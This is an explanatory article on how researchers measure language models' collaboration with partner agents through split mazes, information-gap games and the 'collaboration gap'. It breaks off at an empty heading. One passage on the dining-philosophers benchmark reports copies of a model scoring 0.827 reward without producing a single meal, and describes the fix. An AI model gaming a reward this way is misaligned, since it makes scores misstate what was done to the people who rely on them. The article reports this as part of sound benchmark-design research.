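# Measuring how well language models collaborate with other agents over many turns

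## What collaborative capability is and why it needs its own test

Collaborative capability is how well a language model reaches a shared goal with another agent, as distinct from how well it solves the same problem alone. Developers increasingly build systems in which several models work on one job, each with its own information, tools and permissions. Most benchmarks available for choosing those models test them one at a time.

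A model that can solve a task alone may still fail at it when working with a partner. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on random six-by-six mazes. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, can solve these mazes when it has the full map. In the collaborative version, two independent copies of the model each received a map with about half the cells hidden, but the two maps together showed everything. The copies could write to each other however they liked. They had to agree on every step before taking it, and they had 50 messages to complete a route that averaged seven to nine steps. They reached the goal in 1% of attempts, although on average they got about two-fifths of the way there. Two copies of o3, a stronger OpenAI model that can also solve the mazes alone, reached it in 66%.

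Few of the failures happened because the agents ran out of messages. The rules also allowed an agent to copy its whole map into its first message, which would have given its partner the full maze. In the opening message that Davidson and colleagues print, GPT-4.1-mini instead described only the cells beside the start and asked what its partner could see there. Being able to find a route through a maze did not mean that an agent knew what its partner needed to be told.

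A language-model agent is a language model set up to act over many steps. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a model with added memory, planning and tools that repeatedly observes, reasons, acts and takes in the result. The agents in the maze have no tools, only their own map, the rules and the conversation so far. A turn is one message by one agent. (Some papers count "exchanges" instead, meaning one message from each agent.) A rollout is one complete run of a task, from the first message to the end. Researchers run the same pair many times because a model's output can vary between runs.

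In a split-information design, each agent sees only part of what the task requires, but together the agents have all of it. The halved map is an artificial example of a common situation. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of robots with different sensors and of coding agents that read different files because the whole code base is too large for either. A self-pair is two copies of one model working together, and a mixed pair is two different models. The papers call these "homogeneous" and "heterogeneous" pairs. The self-pair is the cleaner experiment because both partners are equally good at mazes.

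### Can it, will it, and is the team worth having?

Discussions of AI teamwork often conflate three questions. The main one here is whether a model *can* collaborate, which is a question about ability. To measure that ability, researchers give both agents the same goal and no reason to hold anything back, then see whether they reach the goal.

Whether a model *will* collaborate is a question about its inclinations. A model may be able to pass on a fact and still not do it, and a failed rollout looks much the same in either case. This is one reason for using mazes rather than negotiation, which Davidson had studied earlier. Negotiators often gain by withholding information or deceiving the other side, so a bad joint result may reflect good bargaining rather than an inability to collaborate.

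Whether a team does better than one agent is a question about system design, and models can collaborate well even in a team that wasn't needed. According to Qi and colleagues, developers turn to teams because long jobs require many competences, and putting them all in one agent creates conflicts in its instructions and context space. That is a reasonable motive, but Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Collaboration Tax* that developers tend to assume that several capable models with clear roles will outperform any one of them, and rarely test this. The maze experiment doesn't settle the question either, because the experimenters chose to split the map, and an agent with the whole map would usually have done better. A team may be worth using despite its losses when privacy or the amount of information prevents any single agent from seeing everything.

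### Grounding

Much of the difficulty in the maze comes from the need for what psychologists of language call grounding, or making sure that both partners understand a statement, symbol or location in the same way. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that a contribution to a conversation has two parts: one partner presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In one of their examples, from a recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers no. He had not succeeded in asking his question when he first said it. She might not have noticed that he spoke, might have noticed without making out the words, or might have heard them without understanding what he meant, and the two of them had to find out which.

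Understanding is never perfect, so Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion requires only that both partners believe the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. Silence isn't enough to meet it. People look for positive evidence, most often an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a reply that fits what came before, or continued attention, which a speaker can judge from the listener's gaze. They also try to keep their joint effort low. A speaker will often give a rough description and let the partner help repair it, because this takes the two of them less effort than composing a perfect one. When two language models exchange text, there is no gaze to observe, so the evidence has to come from the messages.

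That evidence can be poor. Davidson and colleagues print an exchange between two copies of Grok-3, a model from xAI. One copy wrote positions as row, then column, without saying so, and the other read them as column, then row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) look the same either way, so the opening descriptions matched. Then the copies found that the cell (1,2) was open on one map and a wall on the other, which is impossible in a single maze, but neither questioned the coordinates. The first copy apologised and deferred to its partner's wall. It had also reported the cell below the start as open, which its own map did not show, and the two agreed to move there even though the second copy's map marked that cell as a wall. Each message was polite, relevant and apparently in agreement with the last.

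### How people settled on a way to describe a maze

Davidson and colleagues took the maze from research on human conversation. In *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, Garrod and Anderson (1987) had 29 pairs of Glasgow students play 56 games in total. The partners sat in separate rooms, each in front of a screen showing a maze of boxes joined by paths. Each player saw only their own position and goal. Gates blocked some of the paths, and a player could change the gates only by getting the partner to step onto a switch box marked only on the player's own screen. The players therefore had to keep asking where their partner was and then guide them to a switch box.

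Nobody had told them how to name a box. Garrod and Anderson sorted the 1,396 descriptions of locations in the transcripts into four kinds. The examples below all refer to the same box.

| Kind of description | Example | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Path | "See the bottom right, go two along and two up." | 36.8% |
| Co-ordinate | "I'm at C 4." | 23.4% |
| Line | "Third bottom line, third box from the right." | 22.5% |
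| Figure | "See the rectangle at the bottom right", followed by the speaker's corner of it (top left) | 17.3% |

The meanings of single words also varied between pairs. One pair might use "row" only for vertical lines of boxes, and another only for horizontal ones. Within a pair, though, the partners' descriptions became more alike. Garrod and Anderson could compare two games for 20 pairs. Both partners favoured the same kind of description in 10 of these pairs in the first game and in 19 in the second. We would expect fewer than six of the 20 to match by chance.

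Players seldom reached a shared scheme by discussing it. They openly negotiated one in only 15 of the 56 games, usually after many descriptions, and the scheme they agreed on fitted just 59% of the descriptions that followed. Garrod and Anderson suggest that speakers instead do something that takes less effort, phrasing each description by the same rules that made sense of their partner's last one. This is their reading of the transcripts, since they did not compare games with and without such copying, but it accounts for the convergence without any formal agreement. They also point out that copying can leave a mismatch unnoticed. The centre box of a five-by-five grid is "C 3" from whichever corner the counting starts, so two players can both accept "C 3" and carry on with different schemes. The two copies of Grok-3 had the same problem with their symmetrical start and goal.

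The students' games show how a test of language models could underrate good collaboration. A scoring rule that required an explicit discussion of coordinates would have marked down most of the games, including many in which the partners understood each other well. The study could not measure how much working together hurt the players' performance, because it had no one-player condition for comparison.

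### Working with a stranger

Agents from different companies may have less in common than Garrod and Anderson's students, who shared a language and a university. AI researchers use the term ad hoc teamwork for cooperation with an unknown partner without prior agreement. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) introduces the idea with a bicycle accident in a foreign park. Several strangers run to help. They have the same goal, but they do not know who has a phone, who has first-aid training or who can run fast, and some of them share no language. A pick-up game of soccer is a milder example. The paper challenged the field to build an agent that can work efficiently and robustly with teammates it has never met, on tasks to which each of them can contribute.

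Stone and colleagues also proposed a procedure for deciding which of two agents is the better teammate:

1. Pick a task at random, and draw from a pool of possible teammates a team that can do it to a minimum standard.
2. Remove one member at random.
3. Put the first candidate in the empty place and record the team's score, then do the same with the second candidate.
4. Repeat many times and compare the totals.

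The procedure uses team scores to rank individuals, and the ranking holds only for that kind of task and that pool of partners. This restriction matters for language models too. Pairing a model with a copy of itself gives about the narrowest possible pool, since the only partner has the same habits as the model under test. A model that scores well this way may still collaborate poorly with other partners, and mixed pairs come closer to what Stone and colleagues had in mind.

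### Earlier attempts at cooperating machines

For a long time designers avoided the problem of unfamiliar partners by fixing the language in advance. Davidson and colleagues trace this approach from the 1980s to the agent communication languages of the 1990s, such as KQML, a common format with agreed meanings. The later FIPA standards relied on a shared catalogue of terms and assumed that every agent was cooperative and truthful. By 1998 one reviewer of these languages was complaining that agents from different vendors, or even different research projects, could not communicate. Researchers could use such systems to test whether an agent followed the protocol, but not whether two agents without a protocol would manage to agree on what a word meant. Today's standards for connecting language-model agents, including Anthropic's MCP and Google's A2A, still require every participant to conform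 to an interface specified in advance.

In reinforcement learning, agents learn from reward instead of following a designer's rules. Researchers began applying it to groups of agents in the 1990s. Two cooperative games later became standard tests. In Hanabi, a card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and may give only limited hints. In Overcooked, players share a kitchen and prepare dishes against the clock. Agents that trained together could develop effective signals, but these often worked poorly with other partners. Later work tried to make agents play well with partners they had not trained with and made real progress on Hanabi, but all the players still had the same fixed list of moves and the same reward. This work could not show whether an agent could collaborate with an unfamiliar partner in open-ended language.

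Such agents still struggle to adapt to unfamiliar partners. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) reports that methods meant to adjust to a new partner from the record of play so far often did worse than simple random baselines in a version of Overcooked. Measuring this ability is also laborious because both training and testing depend on building a varied and representative set of teammates, as *JaxAHT* (2026) points out. Sun and colleagues add that Hanabi and Overcooked are demanding even for a player with full information. A low score in these games may therefore come from poor play rather than poor coordination.

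Language models made new tests possible because an agent can now write that row 0, column 0 is the top left corner, as o3 did in its opening message in the maze, and a partner from another company can follow it with no preparation. Yet most studies of language-model teams kept many of the older constraints. They had agents write in a fixed data format, gave them set roles, or led them through a prescribed sequence of criticism and action. This makes the output easy to process, but it also settles in advance many things that partners would otherwise have to work out. Many of the tasks also required a team, so there was no solo result for comparison. Davidson and colleagues chose the maze because one model can solve it alone, and they let the agents decide how to talk about it, apart from a required closing phrase.

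## Designing a task that neither agent can finish alone

Davidson and colleagues put walls in 30% of the cells of their split maze and give each agent its half-hidden map as a block of text symbols. They settle on a six-by-six grid because most models can solve a complete maze of that size alone, but on larger grids most do much worse when they have to combine two half-maps, even without a partner.

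Stepping into a wall ends the game, but both agents must approve each move, so neither can spoil the attempt alone. They can make only one move at a time, which keeps them talking until the end. Messages have no set format, so the agents have to settle how to name a cell, who proposes the next move and what to do when their maps seem to conflict. The instructions also urged them to hurry because the game was timed, which may have discouraged some of the checking that the task requires. The rules did not say plainly that the two agents share one position. In one rollout, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 set off in different directions, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the rules could be read as allowing this.

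A smaller maze, invented for illustration, shows how important it is for the agents to name cells the same way. In it, @ is the start, * is the goal, a dot is an open cell, # is a wall and ? is a hidden cell.

```
Full maze      Agent A's map    Agent B's map
@ . . #        @ . ? #          @ ? . ?
# # . .        ? # . ?          # ? ? .
. . # .        . ? ? .          ? . # ?
. # . *        ? # ? *          . ? . *
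```

The only route goes two steps right, one down, one right and two down. Suppose A gives positions as (row, column) and B reads them as (column, row). A reports that (1,2) is open, meaning the cell to the right of the start. B looks at the cell below the start, sees a wall and says they must leave through (2,1) instead. To A, (2,1) is the cell below the start, which A cannot see, so A agrees. B now believes they went right, while A believes they went down. B then proposes (3,1), which happens to be open on both readings. From there the only ways onward are (3,2) and (4,1), and each agent sees a question mark at both. In a properly split maze no cell is hidden from both agents, so they should be able to infer that they are talking about different cells, and they are stuck if they don't.

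A model can also swap the axes on its own. In a seven-by-seven street map used by Sun and colleagues, one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mixed up rows and columns and listed six walls where its own map had none. The other copy couldn't check the list because its map showed no walls. It corrected some coordinates in the next message but left the false walls in place, and they affected the route.

### Four requirements

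Sun and colleagues turned the maze into a general recipe with four requirements, three of which they took from Davidson and colleagues.

A single agent with all the information should nearly always succeed at the task. Otherwise, the pair's failures could reflect weak puzzle-solving as well as weak coordination. If the task is too hard for anyone, the solo agent and the pair both score near zero, and the lack of a difference looks like perfect collaboration. Two of Sun and colleagues' tasks, a crossword and a puzzle in which the agents connect pairs of endpoints on a grid, didn't meet this requirement. They report the results for both but treat them as exploratory.

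Both views should also be necessary. If one agent's view contained everything, that agent could ignore its partner and match the solo score. A simple check is to give a single agent only one of the views. *Cache Merging as a Convergent Replicated State for Multi-Agent Latent Reasoning* (2026) did this for 100 problems with numerical answers, each made of two text fragments. A small model solved all of them with both fragments, 5% with only the first and 2% with only the second. Some problems use invented units such as the "wog", so that the model can't fill in a conversion factor from memory.

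Splitting information between two agents doesn't guarantee that they must communicate to finish a task. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) had two agents sort objects into four corner bins from opposite sides of a simulated table. Each agent held some of the clues, for instance that two objects belong in the same bin, and only the full set of clues determined the arrangement. Each could reach only its own side and the middle, so the agents sometimes had to pass objects across. Without any communication, some versions of Llama trained on the game still finished more than 81% of the puzzles. These models had learned likely sequences of moves in training and guessed the rest, which led to more rejected placements. Human partners needed about as many steps with silent agents as with ones that communicated,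 but found the silent ones more confusing. A high score in this game is therefore weak evidence that the players shared their clues. Running other tasks once with no messages allowed would show whether they have the same problem.

The third requirement is that a program can check the answer. For the maze, the program computes the shortest route and measures how much of the agents' route is valid. Sun and colleagues object to graders with a random element because they add noise to both the solo and the pair score. This noise shrinks with more rollouts, so a consistent bias seems the greater danger. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids using language models as judges partly because they can favour longer answers. A conversation is usually longer than a solo answer, so a judge with that bias could score the pair too high.

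Finally, the agents should be able to express the same content in several ways. They can number a maze's rows and columns from any of its four corners, start at 0 or 1, and put the row or the column first, which gives sixteen schemes. If both agents had to use one standard format, either could paste its view into a message and the partner could solve the task as if alone. The pair would then match the solo score without having to work out what each other's messages meant.

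The maze meets this last requirement only partly. The agents may describe a cell in sixteen ways, but their maps use the same symbols in the same layout, so an agent that copies out its whole map avoids much of the difficulty. Successful models tend to share their maps early. It is hard to call this a flaw in the agents, since sending the whole map is sensible when it fits in one message. But it means the maze tests an agent's choice of what to say less than one might expect from the number of turns.

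### Thirty-two tasks in three families

Sun and colleagues used these requirements to assemble 32 tasks. Five are games that people play, four are variants of the maze, and the other 23 are standard problems, such as packing items into bins or finding the shortest path through a network. The researchers chose these three families to cover different things that partners can misunderstand.

| Family | What the partners must align | Example | Score |
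|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (11 tasks) | Origin, directions and order of axes | The split maze | Valid part of the route, relative to the shortest route |
| Relational (11 tasks) | Words and categories | Questions about a family tree | Share of questions answered correctly |
| Constraint satisfaction (10 tasks) | Numbering and order | Scheduling events across time zones | Share of events placed when everyone required is free |

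In the family-tree task, each parent-child link is visible to only one agent. If one agent knows that Ana is Ben's mother and the other knows that Ben is Cleo's father, they have to talk to identify Cleo's grandmother. In the scheduling task, each agent knows when a different half of the participants are free, and some events need people from both halves.

The task families also differ in how far an error spreads. One wrong step in a maze can invalidate the rest of the route, while a wrong answer about one grandmother leaves the other answers intact. A misplaced event may take another event's slot. A pair of agents that has the same number of misunderstandings in each family may therefore still lose more points in the maze, so a lower spatial score doesn't necessarily mean that the agents communicate worse about space.

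### Games that resist copying

Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *MT-PINGEVAL*, tackle the copying problem directly. They give the players information that is hard to put into a short text, and they limit how much the players may write. In the main experiments each player has 128 tokens for the whole conversation (a token is a word or part of a word). The idea resembles the "information gap" exercises of language teaching, in which each learner knows something the other needs. There are four kinds of game:

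- **Chess boards.** Each player sees a position from the same game, and together they must decide which came first. A program generated the games from random legal moves, so knowledge of good play is little help. Guessing gives 50%.
- **Image pairs.** Each player sees one image, and they answer a question about both, such as how many of the images show a woman watching a child in a helmet.
- **Image selection.** One player describes an image. The other has to find it among six photographs or, in another version, four geometric shapes, or report that it is not there.
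- **Matching records.** Each player has a table of 9, 16 or 25 people with five attributes, such as name, employer and favourite musician. Exactly one person appears in both tables.

The games differ in how well they resist shortcuts. In the matching game, players can name one person after another until they find the right one, and with enough turns a program that proposes random records does better than most of the models. In the image games, a model may fail because it misreads its own picture rather than because it collaborates poorly. Eisenstein and colleagues ask that one player with both views be able to solve each game, which is a looser version of the "easy alone" requirement.

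### How many messages a game needs

A task can require two agents and still require hardly any conversation. To describe how much conversation a task needs, Eisenstein and colleagues define levels of interactivity. Player 1 holds private information X₁, player 2 holds X₂, and player 1 gives the final answer. Each player follows a rule, f₁ or f₂, that determines what it writes given its private information and the conversation so far. No message may be longer than n tokens, and the players succeed if their expected score is above some threshold c. A game is level-k interactive, for a given n and c, if some pair of rules lets the players succeed with k messages.

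| Level | Messages before player 1 answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Player 1 already knows enough |
| 1 | a = f₂(X₂) | Player 2 names the main object in a photograph |
| 2 | a = f₁(X₁), then b = f₂(X₂, a) | Player 1 asks how many beads are in the other image and compares the reply with its own count |
| 3 | a = f₂(X₂), then b = f₁(X₁, a), then f₂(X₂, a, b) | Player 2 lists its items, player 1 picks out those it also has, and player 2 gives their details |

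Every level-2 game is also a level-3 game, because the players can waste a message. The interesting games are the ones the players can win with k messages but not with k − 1, where k is at least 2.

One pair of tables that Eisenstein and colleagues give for the matching game shows how this works. Alice, who will give the answer, has nine records, including two people called Isabella, one at Tesla and one at HP. Bob also has nine records, and the only name he shares with Alice is Isabella. If messages are limited to ten words and Bob sends his list of names, Alice is left with two Isabellas and an even chance of choosing correctly. They can be certain with two messages if Alice lists her seven different names and Bob replies that his Isabella works at Tesla. If the limit is twenty words, one message is enough, because Bob can send all nine names with their employers. The definition uses the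 average over many such tables, but a game's level still depends on the length limit. It also depends on the threshold, since a player who accepts an even chance needs only Bob's list of names.

With no limit at all, every game that depends on sharing information falls to level 1, because player 2 can send everything. This includes the split maze, where the half-map is only 36 symbols long, so most of the messages serve to get each move approved. The chess game also requires less interaction than it seems to. Captured pieces never return, so the board with more pieces is the earlier one, and a single message with Bob's piece count will often be enough to tell which board came first. A designer who wants to test back-and-forth conversation would have to rule out such summaries or choose boards with equal piece counts.

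No one can calculate a game's level from its rules alone. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a stronger model may find a shorter description or draw more from the one it receives, and so need fewer messages. They use the levels to guide design. The definition requires only that suitable rules exist, not that any model will find them.

### Other ways to make agents depend on each other

In the tasks described so far, the agents needed each other because each lacked information. Splitting information is useful in practice because the experimenter can undo the split by giving both views to one agent. The experimenter can also trace where a fact was lost. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities: the message format has no room for the fact, the sender fails to pick it out, or the receiver gets it but doesn't use it.

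The design also works for tasks that are less like puzzles. Chu and colleagues divide the supporting evidence for general-knowledge questions between two agents, so that each has part of the chain of reasoning. In another of their tasks, five agents with private calendars look for a shared 20-minute slot. A rule against disclosing a whole calendar prevents copying, which Eisenstein and colleagues prevent by length instead. A model may remember the answer to a general-knowledge question from its training, so the one-view check matters more for these questions than for a random maze.

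A second design gives agents different abilities. *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) gives three agents a bomb to defuse. The first sees the bomb but cannot hear. The second holds the manual but can communicate only in gestures, using an alphabet of 42 hand emoji. The third holds the cutters but cannot see. The first agent has to describe the bomb to the second, read the gestures that come back, and tell the third what to cut. This resembles real systems in which agents have different tools and permissions, and it tests whether an agent takes account of what its teammates can receive. Despite explicit instructions about the roles, the agents often tried to use channels that their teammates did not have.

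This design makes the comparison with solo work less clear. A single copy of GPT-5.6 Luna with every view, the manual and the cutters solved 90% of the puzzles, while a team of three copies solved 41%. But the solo agent gained the missing facts and abilities at once and no longer had to gesture, so the difference could come from any of the three changes. The benchmark also shows why the task must be easy for an agent working alone. In one group of puzzles, the safe wire depends on flashes of light that later disappear from the agents' chat history. The solo agent and the team both solved 44% of the basic versions, but they scored the same only because the solo agent had lost the record of the flashes too.

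In a third design, the agents compete for shared resources. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses Dijkstra's dining philosophers, a classic computer science problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at the same moment, none of them can ever get a second one, which is called deadlock. Even philosophers who understand the rules must avoid all doing the same thing, which is difficult for copies of one model.

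Software agents that need the same file or server can block each other much as the dining philosophers do, and the agents can be compared with the problem's well-known solutions. But as a measure of collaborative capability, the task is very sensitive to its set-up. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of episodes when they all acted at once without messages. Three rounds of discussion before each move brought this down to zero, as did telling alternate philosophers to start with opposite forks. Seating ten philosophers instead of five cut the rate from 90% to 10%. Philosophers who moved at random deadlocked in only 13% of episodes, clearly less often than four of the five models tested. Moving at random helps agents avoid all doing the same thing, but it would make them poor partners. The task also has no useful solo version, because a lone philosopher with two forks has nothing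 to coordinate.

The scoring also needs care, because agents can earn reward without completing the task. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026) describes a version in which an episode can end without deadlock even though nobody has eaten. The reward combined avoiding deadlock and producing meals, and five copies of Mistral Small playing together averaged 0.827 without a single meal. Hasan and BusiReddyGari close this loophole by counting an episode as deadlocked if time runs out before all the philosophers have eaten enough.

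Of the three designs, split information is the best starting point for measuring how well a model works with a partner, because the solo version gives the agent the missing facts without changing what the agent can do. Split abilities and shared resources are better for finding out whether a particular system will break down.

### What puzzles leave out

Sun and colleagues used programs to generate all 32 of their tasks, and they acknowledge that these differ from the work companies give to teams of agents, such as editing code or sorting bug reports. That work has a wider range of acceptable answers and less clear feedback. Davidson and colleagues conjecture that the collaboration gap would be larger there. For example, two coding agents with different files would have to exchange facts and also agree on where new files go, which package versions to use and how to write the code.

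That is plausible, but real work also offers help that is missing from the maze. A software project may have written conventions, tests that reveal a misunderstanding and a shared record of changes. Whether the gap grows or shrinks outside the maze depends on how much these help compared with the difficulty of having more to agree on, which can't be determined from puzzle scores.

The designer of a puzzle also makes sure that the two agents' views are accurate and together contain the answer, and the instructions usually tell each agent that its partner has the missing part. An agent doing real work often lacks these assurances. It may have to find out who knows something, decide whether to believe them, and recognise when nobody on the team has the information.

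## Separating collaboration from problem solving

When two agents fail a task that splits the information between them, the model may be unable to solve the problem, unable to merge two partial views, or unable to work with a partner. Researchers can tell these causes apart by running the same model on the same problems under three conditions.

| Condition | What the model receives | Who produces the answer |
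|---|---|---|
| Solo-full | The whole problem | One agent |
| Solo-distributed | Both partial views, not yet merged | One agent |
| Self-pair | One partial view for each copy | Two copies, through conversation |

In the maze, the solo-distributed agent gets a single prompt with both half-hidden maps and a note that they show the same maze. It has the same information as the pair but doesn't need to communicate it to another agent. If it does worse than the solo-full agent, the loss comes from merging the maps. If the self-pair does even worse, the additional loss comes from some aspect of working as a pair.

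Working alone, about a third of the 32 models that Davidson and colleagues tested did markedly worse with two half-maps than with the complete map. Without the solo-distributed condition, which is easy to leave out, this loss would have looked like poor teamwork.

### The gap and its ratio form

Sun and colleagues define the collaboration gap, which they call the "collaboration tax", for one model on one task:

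```
gap       = solo-full score − self-pair score
ratio gap = gap / solo-full score
```

Each score is an average over 50 rollouts and lies between 0 and 1. A positive gap means the pair does worse than the model alone. For a mixed pair, the stronger member's solo score replaces the solo-full score.

The ratio form is useful when models have different solo scores. A model that falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and a model that falls from 0.4 to 0.2 both have a gap of 0.2, but the first has lost 22% of its solo score and the second has lost 50%.

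*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) shows the same thing with real data, in a comparison with people. Small groups were given three decision problems in which the facts known to everyone favoured a wrong option. Each member also had a fact that the others didn't, and the right choice became clear only when the group combined these facts. Members weren't told that their information differed, so the task was harder in this respect than the maze.

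| | Alone, all facts | Alone, partial facts | Group, after discussion | Gap | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 12.5% | 38.5% | 21.9 points | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3% | 0.8% | 23.3% | 50.0 points | 68% |

GPT-4.1 scored higher than the human participants when it had all the facts and lower when it had to get them from other agents. People scored 12.5% with partial facts before discussion and 60.4% with all the facts, so discussion could have raised their score by 47.9 points. The actual gain was 26.0 points, or 54% of that. GPT-4.1 achieved 31% of its possible gain.

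Random variation affects both scores in the subtraction. If a model passes a task about half the time in each condition, 50 rollouts per condition give a standard error of about 0.1 on the difference. Scores that give partial credit usually vary less, but a difference of 0.05 on a single task still means little, so it is safer to pool many tasks.

### How the loss divides on 32 tasks

Sun and colleagues ran all three conditions with eleven models on their spatial, relational and constraint-satisfaction tasks. These are the averages over all the models:

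| Task family | Solo-full | Solo-distributed | Self-pair | Cost of merging | Cost of coordinating | Coordinating as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 0.049 | 0.273 | 85% |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 0.028 | 0.172 | 86% |
| Constraint satisfaction | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 0.026 | 0.103 | 80% |

On the spatial tasks, an agent with the complete problem scored 0.748. An agent with both partial views scored 0.699, so having to merge them lowered the score by 0.049. Two copies of the agent with one view each scored 0.426, a further drop of 0.273. Splitting the views between two copies therefore accounts for 85% of the total drop of 0.322.

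The gap is 0.200 for relational tasks (0.028 from merging and 0.172 from coordinating) and 0.129 for constraint tasks (0.026 from merging and 0.103 from coordinating). As ratios, the losses are 43% for spatial tasks, 22% for relational tasks and 15% for constraint tasks. Sun and colleagues report slightly higher ratios of 44%, 24% and 15% because they calculate a ratio for each model and task and then average. The spatial gap is two and a half times the constraint gap, but merging and coordinating account for nearly the same shares of both.

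The coordinating loss was three to ten times the merging loss for all eleven models, so the pattern isn't due to a few weak ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that models lose little performance from the reasoning needed to combine two views but a lot from doing it jointly, and that the failures therefore reflect behaviour more than limits of ability.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the subtraction doesn't fully support the second half. A solo-distributed agent sees both views as the experimenters wrote them. In a pair, each agent sees only its own view and has to reconstruct the other from its partner's messages, which may describe a few cells at a time and number them differently. Keeping track of a partly described map over many messages takes reasoning that the solo-distributed condition doesn't test. A model could be good at merging two clearly presented maps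 and still lack the skill to merge its own map with one described in messages.

### Why an ideal solo agent cannot do worse than a pair

Sun and colleagues prove that the gap can't be negative if the solo agent is optimal, meaning that no other way of getting from the full problem to an answer has a higher expected score.

The proof starts with any two agents and any rules for their conversation. A solo agent with the full problem can work out what each of the two would see, since their views are parts of it, then simulate their conversation and read off the answer. Simulating the pair is therefore one way for a solo agent to reach an answer, so an optimal solo agent does at least as well as the pair. In the maze, a perfect solo agent could hide the cells itself, play both parts and submit the route they agreed on, and would use a better method if it knew one.

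Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, reach the same result through information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team produces from C. The data processing inequality then gives

```
I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)
```

where I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C contains about Y. Rewriting information as messages can lose some of what bears on the answer but can't add any. It follows that the lowest error rate achievable from C is no higher than the lowest achievable from M.

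Both arguments are about what is possible with unlimited skill and computation, but a language model with the whole maze in its prompt may still overlook a wall. Tran and Kiela say a team might match or outperform a single agent if the single agent makes poor use of a long or noisy prompt, or if the team does more computation in total.

Tran and Kiela tested how much computation matters on questions that require several facts to answer. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same budget of "thinking tokens", the text a model generates while reasoning before it answers. With a budget of 100 tokens, too small for useful reasoning, some teams did better than the single agent. At every larger budget, the single agent had the best score or one statistically indistinguishable from the best. The experiment doesn't measure a collaboration gap, because Tran and Kiela didn't divide the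 facts between agents. The results do suggest checking how much computation each side used before crediting a team's advantage to teamwork.

### When the gap is negative

On the constraint tasks, Sun and colleagues found negative gaps for two strong models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They explain that a model can behave differently in a conversation than it does alone, so the solo run doesn't show the best it can do. That is reasonable, but it leaves open what the conversation added.

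In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model, one leader and two workers, decide who should do which of ten jobs. Each copy knew its own resources and only part of the shared ones. A plan that broke a resource limit scored zero, and any other plan scored its value as a percentage of the best possible plan. For comparison, a single agent with all the information made the decision in one round. An extra condition helps separate collaboration from problem solving. It gave every team member all the information, so the agents still discussed the plan but had no missing facts to exchange.

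The table gives the scores when the agents could also use a mathematical solver. The "usual gap" is the solo score minus the split-information team's score. The "cost of splitting" is the fully informed team's score minus the split-information team's score.

| Model | Solo-full | Fully informed team | Split-information team | Usual gap | Cost of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 93.41 | 99.08 | 76.06 | 17.35 | 23.02 |
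| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.33 | 93.87 | 80.59 | 8.74 | 13.28 |
| GLM-4.7 | 63.39 | 81.54 | 64.36 | −0.97 | 17.18 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.79 | 96.32 | 67.98 | −23.19 | 28.34 |

GPT-4.1-mini's team lost 28 points when the information was split, the largest loss in the table, though the difference from GPT-5.1's loss is within the margin of error. Yet by the usual gap, GPT-4.1-mini is by far the best collaborator of the four, since it does 23 points better in a team than alone. The gap is negative because its solo score was so poor. Working alone, it broke a resource limit in more than half of the problems, while three fully informed copies that discussed the plan broke a limit in fewer than 2%.

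After reading the transcripts, Wang and colleagues say the discussion gave the agents a chance to reflect and correct errors. The single agent had little chance to do either, because it answered in one round without a review step and the researchers had switched off the models' internal reasoning. A single agent allowed to check its plan might have caught many of the same errors.

All four models did better in a fully informed team than alone, and worse once the team's information was split. The usual gap combines these two effects, so a gap near zero, like GLM-4.7's, can mean that discussion helped substantially and having to share information hurt about as much. Neither the maze study nor Sun and colleagues report results for a fully informed pair, so they can't separate the two effects.

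### Low solo scores

The spatial solo-full average is only 0.748, well below the near-certain success that Sun and colleagues require. Low solo scores can hide a gap or widen it. A model that finds routes unreliably may make more mistakes when it has to discuss every part of the route, and the subtraction would count those mistakes as coordination failures.

Part of the problem is that a task can be easy for one model and hard for another. Across all 32 tasks, GPT-5 has a solo-full average of 0.994, but GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, has an average of 0.575, so the tasks don't meet the requirement for GPT-4o-mini. Leaving out the two tasks that Sun and colleagues treat as exploratory barely changes the overall ratio gap, from 28.1% to 27.8%, and doesn't address the weak models' low scores on the other tasks.

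The clearest evidence comes from models that rarely fail alone. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.932, a gap of 0.062. In the maze study, about half of the models solved the complete maze almost perfectly, but many of these still did much worse in pairs, so hard puzzles don't fully explain the gap. It is harder to determine how much of the pooled 0.322 on spatial tasks comes from weak puzzle-solving, because the models best at the puzzles may also be the best at collaborating.

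### The review step

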